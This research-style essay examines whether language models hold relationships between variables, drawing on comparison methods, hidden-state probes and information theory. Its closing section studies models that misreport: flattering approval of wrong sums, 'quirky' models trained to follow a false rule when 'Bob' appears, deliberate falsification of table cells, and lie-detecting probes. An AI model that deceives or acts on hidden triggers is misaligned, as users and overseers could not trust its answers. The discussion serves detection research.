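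Kabus and colleagues compared these estimates with the answers to their 50 direct requests for each correlation. The direct answers typically had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3, and for air pollution and total lung capacity they split into a positive group and a negative group. The comparison method's 95% confidence intervals were narrower than the spread of the direct answers.

The direct spread describes single answers, while each comparison estimate pools hundreds, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the main analysis, 64 correlations took 52,545 requests, or about 820 each. The average of 50 direct answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06, although averaging wouldn't make sense where the answers disagree about the sign.

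Steady estimates can also be wrong. Kabus and colleagues judged theirs clinically plausible but had no patient data to check them against, and they acknowledge that the method recovers what the model implies rather than what is true of patients.

Some errors are visible even without patient data, because the correlations among three variables limit one another. The method gave diffusing capacity a correlation of 0.67 with the share of a breath that patients can blow out in the first second, and 0.75 with total lung capacity. The correlation between those other two variables must then lie in the range

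0.67 × 0.75 ± √((1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.75²)) ≈ 0.50 ± 0.49

The method's estimate was −0.55. No group of patients could have all three correlations, and the discrepancy is much too large to be a rounding error. Perhaps the model's estimates for different pairs of variables reflected different kinds of patients. Even if its values are wrong, a complete simulated dataset can't produce this contradiction, because every correlation comes from the same rows.

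The estimates also shrank towards zero when Patients 1 and 2 both had unusually high or low values. If the model used a single correlation for everyone, the choice of comparison patients shouldn't affect the estimates.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that comparisons can improve accuracy. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of test questions. Its rank correlation was 0.404 when it compared questions in pairs and 0.183 when it rated them one at a time. Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn such choices into scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that the model gives each item a hidden score and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends on their two scores. A user could rank fifty countries by birth rate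 this way, but would again be filling in a table, with comparisons in place of stated values.

### Reading values from hidden states

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain better estimates than its written answers. They gave Llama 3 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They then took the 4,096 numbers in the model's 25th layer at the last token and trained a linear probe to predict the real value from them. Their main datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed companies. For the county data, they tested the probe only on counties in US states left out of its training.

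For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers were at least as good as the probe's predictions. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages 90 or more days overdue, the probe was much better. Across the county and company variables, the rank correlation with the real values was on average 16 percentage points higher for the probe's predictions than for the written answers of the 8B and 70B Llama models.

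Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, but its answers for several other variables bunched on a few numbers. The probe's predictions didn't bunch, although they weren't exact either. So the hidden states seem to distinguish between counties for which the model writes the same answer.

Reasoning in writing didn't close the gap between written answers and a probe. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason, on 500 counties or companies per variable. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, and the ordinary model used 8. QwQ did substantially better on the three county variables where the ordinary model had done worst, but it wasn't consistently better overall. A probe on the ordinary model beat both models' written answers on most variables.

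Another way to use what a model knows about a place is to ask for related facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, had GPT-4o suggest features that might predict a variable, such as traffic volume for air pollution, and rate each city on them from 0 to 10. They trained a separate predictor on these ratings and real values of the variable. Here are four of their 41 tasks, with the typical error in each variable's own units:

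| Variable | Predictor using GPT-4o's ratings | GPT-4o asked directly | Always giving the real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution, European cities | 3.59 | 2.16 | 4.13 |
| Home values, US cities | 184.32 | 23.96 | 238.02 |
| Average traffic speed, cities worldwide | 7.05 | 10.44 | 10.02 |
| Life expectancy, English cities | 2.59 | 13.10 | 2.90 |

The predictor did better than direct answers on 37 of the 41 tasks. The four exceptions were on well-known subjects such as home values and COVID-19. On 29 tasks, direct answers were less accurate than guessing the real average every time. They also sometimes bunched on a few values, as they had for the US counties. When asked about mining output in 245 Chinese cities, GPT-4o answered 5 or 50 in 93.9% of cases.

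These errors make the model's estimates look less informative than they were. The predictor learned the right general level of each variable from real data, so it was very unlikely to miss life expectancy by 13. A model that ranked the cities correctly but overestimated every value would do badly on this measure. Buckmann and colleagues avoid this problem by using rank correlations. Li and colleagues also tried several kinds of predictor and reported the best result for each task, which favours the predictors.

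With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ratings and hidden states worked about equally well. The model may therefore be able to write down much of the useful information in its hidden states when asked for the right features.

### Hidden factual knowledge

For facts with a single correct answer, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge by how well it ranks possible answers. Each answer gets a score, and every correct answer is compared with every plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal computations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives clearly more knowledge than any score based on output probabilities.

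One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the following scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
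| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with output scores on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one question, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. The probe measured more knowledge than the best output score for every model and type of question, by a relative 40% on average (equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70). The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

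On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. But choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Larger models also have trouble producing facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without probes and found that both failed to recall 11–12% of facts, even with reasoning switched on.

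Probes do much worse in some other tests. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe separated true sentences from false ones such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The probe reached 83% accuracy with Llama 2 7B. They then chose false sentences that were plausible according to the model, and the best probe scored 77%. When they trained and tested probes on the models' own answers to trivia questions, average accuracy was only 55–59%, not much better than guessing.

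The trivia test was unusually hard because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Their probe also had to label each answer true or false, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe only had to rank answers to the same question. Both results can therefore be right, but a probe that finds hidden knowledge in one setting may fail in another.

A model's output probabilities may also contain information that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of its hidden states could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's probabilities for "yes"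 and "no" scored 0.887. "Yes" was always more probable, but its lead tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states.

For the 8B Qwen model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008. Buckmann and colleagues mainly compared their probe with the number the model wrote, so some of their 16-point gap might disappear if they used the probabilities the model gave to other numbers. This can't account for all of Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared their probe with output probabilities and still found a gap.

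### Does a probe find information or add it?

A probe learns from correct answers, so it might supply information that the model never had. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train a probe to identify each word's part of speech, then train it again with a random part of speech assigned to each word. The hidden states can't contain these random labels, so a high score on this control task means that the probe has memorised them. They call the difference between the real and control scores selectivity. A probe that gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the hidden states contain parts of speech.

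Selectivity is an imperfect measure because control scores depend on more than the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control scores also fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model.

For numerical variables, researchers can shuffle the real values, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does for numbers in a sequence. Shuffling would add little to the county experiment, though, because a probe tested on unseen states can't succeed by memorising the counties it trained on.

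But the probe could still learn a relationship from the real values it is trained on. Suppose the hidden states show that a county is poor but contain nothing about its mortgages. Training on real data could teach the probe that poor counties have more overdue mortgages, and it would then make good predictions for new counties. The relationship would have come from the real data, with the model supplying only the fact that a county is poor. This matters for relational questions because the user wants to get the relationship from the model.

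The company data suggest that this happens. Buckmann and colleagues also tried a prompt that contained only the entity's name. For most company variables, it worked as well as a prompt that named the variable. The name-only prompt didn't specify a variable, so the probe must have learned from the real values which features of a company go with, for example, its total assets.

They also found that a probe trained on 50 real values beat the written answers on nearly all variables. So few labels limit how much the probe can have learned from them, but 50 counties are enough to learn a simple link between poverty and overdue mortgages.

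A better control is to train without any real values of the target variable. When Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network only on the other variables, it usually did worse than the language model's written answers. When they added those answers to the training data as if they were correct, the network beat the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. Errors in individual answers partly cancel out when a network learns a pattern across many counties.

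That gain can't come from real values of the target variable, because the network was given none. Some of it could come from the other variables, for which the network was given real values. The gain is less than half of the 16-point gain from ordinary probes, although the two averages cover different sets of variables. So part of the ordinary probes' advantage may come from their labels.

Probes can sometimes work without labels. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) used label-free probes for tasks such as judging text quality, and they did better than prompting in all but one test.

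The objection is weaker against the work on hidden facts. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and for questions about spouses they removed people who appeared as answers in the test. A probe trained on the remaining questions can learn how hidden states differ between correct and incorrect answers, but it can't learn who makes the Volvo B58 from a correct answer about an author.

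A probe might also learn what correct answers tend to look like. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on 39 questions, each with both correct and incorrect answers to choose from. A probe picked a correct answer 34 times, and a method using only visible features did so 35 times.

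A probe's score means little without a suitable comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, this shows only that the probe can't read the information at the chosen point in the model, not that the information is absent. Even a successful probe may read something that the model doesn't use, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

A user could train one probe for birth rates and another for democracy scores, then correlate their predictions. This would produce another table, with the same risk of shared errors if both probes relied mostly on how rich a country is. The user would also need real values of both variables to train the probes, and could calculate a correlation from those values without the model.

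## Was the relationship already in the model?

Zabaleta and Lehman described the information about the countries they studied as latent in the model. They meant the values of the variables, which the model could write out cell by cell. It's harder to say whether the correlations were in the model too. They were if it's enough that the software added no facts to the model's replies, but not if something in the model had to state or use a correlation before the software computed it. The answer may also depend on how the researchers chose the variables, worded the requests and analyzed the data.

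### A calculation can't add facts

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing can improve someone's predictions of another. The data-processing inequality limits what a calculation can do to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is some data (here, the model's replies), t is any fixed calculation on the data (the formula for a correlation), and Y is whatever the data are about (the real countries). The correlation can't contain more information about the countries than the replies did, and it usually contains much less. Many different tables have a correlation of −0.87, so nobody could work out Arland's birth rate from that number.

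*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) presents a similar result for individual pieces of data, and compares processing uninformative data to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. If a model made up its fifty birth rates, running a regression on them can't make them evidence about real births.

Requesting more rows from the same model has a limit too. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that as a simulated survey gained respondents, its answers moved closer to the real distribution at first, then stopped at a fixed distance from it, while growing samples of real answers kept getting closer.

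The inequality allows a summary to be more accurate than the individual values behind it. If each of a model's birth rates is off by about 5 per 1,000 and the errors are independent, the average of fifty is typically off by 5 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.7 per 1,000. The fifty replies together contained enough information to estimate the average that accurately, although no single reply did.

It also doesn't show which way of asking gets closer to the truth. The direct estimate and the cells come from the same weights, but the model doesn't calculate the estimate from the cells it writes.

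So the software added no facts, but that isn't enough to settle whether the relationship was already in the model. By the same reasoning, the correlation was already in the published country data before anyone calculated it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them. An interceptor who can't decrypt the messages still doesn't know the plans.

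### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader with a limited set of prediction methods. The reader gives a probability to each possible outcome and pays a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual outcome gets smaller. If the penalty is −log₂ of that probability, the result is in bits:

usable information = average penalty without the data − average penalty with the data

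Both averages assume that the reader uses the best method in the set. For a reader who can use every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose researchers prepare many tables of fifty countries, half with a positive correlation and half with a negative one, and no single cell gives the sign away. A reader has to guess the sign. Without a table, the best anyone can do is to give each sign 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. This is how much usable information each reader then gets:

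| Reader | From the table | From the computed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Can do any calculation | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Can look at only one number | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The calculation created a bit of usable information for the reader who can look at only one number, but none for the other reader.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it more carefully, saying that such a calculation leaves the inequality intact because it only makes existing information easier to use. The two accounts don't disagree mathematically, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

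A model that has to answer immediately can make only limited use of the information in its weights. It may be unable to combine a hundred stored values without writing them down, while regression software can do so easily once it receives them. The correlation would then be available only to the software, even though both depended on the same stored facts.

However, one bad answer doesn't prove this. The definition assumes the reader uses the best method, and Zabaleta and Lehman don't report looking for a better way to ask for the correlations. Their average error of 0.483 therefore sets only a lower limit on what the model could have used in a direct answer.

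*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to learning. The program AlphaZero learned to play board games from only the rules and a learning algorithm, without any human games. Both are short to write down, so traditional theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any person. An observer with unlimited computation could work out every consequence of the rules directly, but one with limited computation gains a great deal from seeing games played.

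The auctions that Manning and colleagues simulated fit this description. GPT-4 already had the budgets, which nearly determine the price, but a summary of earlier auctions still helped it.

Finzi and colleagues also propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. It could help estimate how much a new model would learn from a simulated table, but it wouldn't show whether the model that wrote the table had already learned the relationship.

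### What follows from a belief

Philosophers face a similar question about people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes there are eight planets. This person also seems to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody stores all those beliefs separately. Many philosophers therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which the mind stores, from implicit ones, which it doesn't. On one proposal, a person implicitly believes whatever they can swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs.

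"Swiftly" has no exact cutoff. Someone asked whether 97 is prime usually tries a few divisions first, and would say afterwards that they had worked it out rather than believed it all along. Computing a correlation across fifty countries takes about 500 arithmetic steps, so by this test the correlation is also worked out rather than already believed.

A model might be said to believe that the correlation between birth rates and democracy is negative without having any belief about whether it is −0.5 or −0.87. It could quickly infer from a few well-known countries that high birth rates go with less democracy, and it may also have read this many times. That would fit GPT-4's guesses about the simulated experiments, which mostly had the right sign and the wrong size.

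The answer also depends partly on how a mind stores what it knows. Some philosophers think beliefs are more like a map than a list of sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town at once, with no further reasoning. If a model's knowledge of countries were like a map, the relationship would be part of what it stores, but if it were more like a list, the model would have to derive the relationship from separate facts. The experiments with countries can't distinguish between these possibilities.

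The encyclopedia also describes a chess computer that nearly always brings its queen out early. Its program contains no such instruction, and the habit results from many other rules. A language model could use a relationship in the same way without being able to state it. If it has no stored democracy score for Eritrea, it may infer a low one from the country's poverty or high birth rate. In that case it would be wrong to answer "no", because something in the model used the relationship before the software computed it.

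If the model infers one variable from the other, the relationship was already in the model, and the table is poor evidence about the world. The table is good evidence if the model recalls both values separately, and in that case the relationship may be new. Shuffling the democracy scores in the prompts would help to distinguish these cases.

Other philosophers, called dispositionalists, think a belief is a pattern of behaviour that includes agreeing with a statement and acting as if it were true. On their view, a model that states a correlation of −0.5 but fills in a table with data whose correlation is −0.87 has two conflicting dispositions, and there may be no single fact about which correlation it believes.

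### What people and software put in

The data-processing inequality covers a fixed calculation on the model's replies. Real procedures include other things, and some of those carry information about the world. These are the main ones in the country experiment:

| Contribution | What Zabaleta and Lehman did | Could it supply the relationship? |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Drew 50 countries at random from 155 | No |
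| Variables | Chose democracy as the outcome, and drew 10 indicators at random from 120 | Hardly, beyond the idea that such indicators might go with democracy |
| Wording | Compared four kinds of prompt using real data | Only to a small extent |
| Estimator | Used standard linear regression | No, but it can miss relationships that aren't straight lines |
| Real values | Used them for scoring, and tried sample values in some prompts | Yes, if enough of them enter the prompts or the training |
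| Selection of results | Asked directly for the correlations of only some indicators | Unknown, because they don't explain the choice |

The random draws matter because they prevented the researchers from picking countries that fit a pattern. But when the method is used as intended, a person starts with a hypothesis, such as that horror writers had worse childhoods, and chooses what counts as a bad childhood. The model then fills in the cells.

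Choosing one of four prompts by its results on real data adds at most two bits of outside information, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the chosen prompt. The other variations that Zabaleta and Lehman tried might add a few more bits, but that is still far too little to fill in 550 cells. The prompt mostly determined how much of the model's information appeared in its output. For the country table, then, nearly all the information about the relationship must have come from the model.

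Selecting among settings can improve the fit much more when there are many settings and only one number to match. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, 232 combinations of settings gave usable correlations between two psychological scales. These ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, with an average gap of 0.005 between results. Picking one of the 232 adds almost eight bits of information, enough to match nearly any target correlation in that range.

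The study also compared the simulated samples with a human benchmark, which used the correlation in half of the people to estimate the correlation in the other half. In a typical split, fewer than half of the combinations beat this benchmark, but at least one did in 99.7% of splits. The most successful combination beat the benchmark in 89% of the splits where the study could score that combination. It used GPT-5-nano, gave the model no personal details about the respondents, and requested each scale separately. Unless the requests had something else in common, any correlation between the simulated people's two scores therefore arose by chance. A researcher who picked this combination because it matched the human data would have got the relationship from the human data.

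The estimator can also bring in knowledge. Xu and colleagues show that for a reader limited to linear regression, usable information is measured by the share of variation that the regression explains. A better choice of variables can raise that share without any new data. In the auctions, using only the second-highest budget raised it, but Manning and colleagues chose that budget based on auction theory, so they supplied the theory.

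Real labels are the most obvious addition, as with the probes trained on real mortgage figures.

### Testing the model alone and with tools

A model that answers a direct question poorly may still have the information. When a table and a regression produce a good answer, that result depends on the tools and the people who set them up as well as on the model. It doesn't show that the model would consider the relationship when asked for advice on population policy.

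The right test depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to find out what a determined user could get from a model has to let it fill in tables and run code, because failing a direct question could make the model look safer or less useful than it is. Finding out how the model will behave in ordinary conversation requires testing it in ordinary conversation.

A report could cover both by giving these figures side by side:

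| Figure to report | Published for the country experiment |
|---|---|
| Error of the direct estimate, with the exact question and whether the model could reason or run code | 0.483, without the question or these conditions |
| Accuracy of the cells | Average correlation of 0.770 with the real indicators |
| Error of the relationship computed from the cells | Only a plot |
| Difference between the direct estimate and the computed relationship | Only a plot |
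| Everything that people supplied, with the number of versions they tried | Partly |
| Result of the same procedure with something simpler in place of the model | None |

The difference between the direct estimate and the computed relationship is the most useful of these for the question of latent knowledge, and it requires no real data. If the model's cells have a correlation of −0.87 and its direct estimate is −0.5, the estimate differs from the correlation in its own values by 0.37. This is true even if the real correlation turns out to be −0.5, which would make the direct estimate right and the cells wrong.

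The last row shows how well the rest of the procedure works without the model. For countries, the substitute could be a formula that predicts every indicator from income per person. According to Bang and colleagues, a statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated respondents in the Lithuanian survey of employees. Where a substitute does as well as the model, a good result is little evidence of what the model has learned.

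### Would it help with a model that misreports?

In the cases so far, the model has answered as well as it could. In the AI safety problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a model may contain the correct information but output something else.

An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests how externalising might help. The researchers showed a small Qwen model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Before any further training, the model was right only 52.6% of the time and tended to approve wrong answers. It can almost certainly add two digits. A user who asked it for the sum and had software compare the sum with the answer would probably have avoided the flattery, because the model would not have had to contradict anyone. The researchers didn't try this, but instead trained the model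 with descriptions of how easily the person judging it could be swayed. This raised its accuracy to 73.8% on average, though three of the nine training runs failed.

That works only if the model is honest about the parts, and a model can falsify cells as well as conclusions. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 "quirky" models that do something close to this, one for each combination of eight open models and twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a false rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the false rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true.

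If such a model wrote out sums instead of judging them, every answer for sums from 10 to 89 would be exactly 10 too high. Although every cell in the table would be wrong, the cells would be consistent with one another, so a regression of the results on the two numbers would still correctly find that adding one to either number adds one to the sum.

Other falsehoods destroy the relationship with very little effort. In the five-country table, swapping the democracy scores of Arland and Estova changes the sum of the products from −75 to 45, and the correlation from −0.87 to

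45 ÷ 86.6 ≈ 0.52

The table's advantage is that a user can check it. If a model falsifies the entries for ten of fifty countries and the user looks up ten countries at random, the user has about a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry. But the user then has to tell a falsified value from an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are common at a cell fidelity of 0.77.

Separate requests also hide the purpose of the table. A request for Namibia's democracy score doesn't reveal that the user plans to correlate it with birth rates. To distort that correlation, the model would have to guess the plan and adjust each country's score according to its birth rate, in conversations that share no memory. The user can make this harder by requesting values that are linked by arithmetic. A country with 20 million people and 25 births per 1,000 has 500,000 births a year. A model that lowers the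 rate to 15 in one conversation has to give 300,000 births in another to stay consistent. However, a quirky model doesn't need to guess the user's plan, because the name "Bob" in each prompt is enough to trigger the false rule.

Consistency is an unreliable sign of honesty. Bang and colleagues cite work in which models answered survey questions "too consistently", so invented answers can agree with each other more than real ones do. Models also give inconsistent answers when no deception is involved. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with two real surveys. For the American survey, the distributions that models stated were 0.011 to 0.023 away from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. The distributions formed by the same models' single answers were 0.056 to 0.090 away.

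*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) uses many small answers to detect lies. After a statement that may be a lie, the researchers ask the model the same 48 yes-or-no questions, whatever the statement was. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer affects another. A logistic regression then estimates from the answers whether the statement was a lie. This analysis takes place outside the model, but the regression has to be trained on known lies, so it also depends on labels that aren't in the model's replies.

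Reading the hidden states is the main alternative. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Two kinds of probe that learn mostly without labels each recovered 54% in this harder test, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the prompts.

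Newer results are less encouraging. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, often tracking whether the model was following its instructions or how probable its reply was, rather than whether the reply was true. Probes could fail in the same way on a model that plays a role while it fills in a table.

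The closest thing to a direct test of whether a false relationship carries over into simulated data comes from the trust game that Mannekote and colleagues studied. They first had each model rank groups of people by how trusting they would be. They then put a ranking into the prompt of the simulated players, either the model's own or an altered one, and measured how closely the players' payments followed it. These are the rank correlations:

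| Ranking in the players' prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Llama models were far more consistent when the prompt included their own rankings, so a user who leaves a model's stated conclusion in the prompt may get a table that merely agrees with it. When the rankings were altered, the data the models wrote mostly didn't follow them. This is some evidence that models have difficulty producing individual cases that fit a relationship they wouldn't have stated.

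Using such a mismatch as a lie detector would be risky. Without any ranking in the prompt, the models' behaviour matched their stated views at only 0.40 to 0.50, so a mismatch is normal even when nobody has asked for a false relationship. These were older open models with no training in deception. A model with such training might keep its cells and conclusions much more consistent, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test in which a quirky model fills in a table.
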